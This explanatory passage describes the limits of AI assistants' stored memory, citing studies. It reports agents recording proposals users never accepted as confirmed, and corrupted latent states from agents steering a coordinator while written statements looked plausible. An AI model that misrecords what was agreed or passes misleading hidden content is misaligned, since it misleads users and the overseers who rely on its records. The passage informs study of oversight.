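The memory a user can read may also be incomplete or wrong. Jarin and colleagues audited five assistants and found that direct questions revealed more than the visible memory did, by an average of 21 percentage points. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that when agents stored proposals the user had never accepted, they recorded between 86% and 100% of them as confirmed. For example, if an assistant suggested year-first dates and the employee ignored the suggestion, the assistant might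 still record that the firm had adopted them.

Some external memory, such as cartridges and soft prompts, consists of numbers, like the weights, so people can't read it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls stored internal states of this general kind "latent memory". A developer can delete such a file or go back to an earlier version, but can't open it and correct a single line, as they could in a text file.

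Keeping readable text alongside a latent memory doesn't ensure that a reader can tell when the memory is corrupted. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), agents based on a small model sent a coordinator their internal states along with written statements. A corrupted state could steer the coordinator's decision even when the written statement looked plausible. A digital seal can show whether someone altered a state after an agent produced it, but not whether the agent put something misleading in it.
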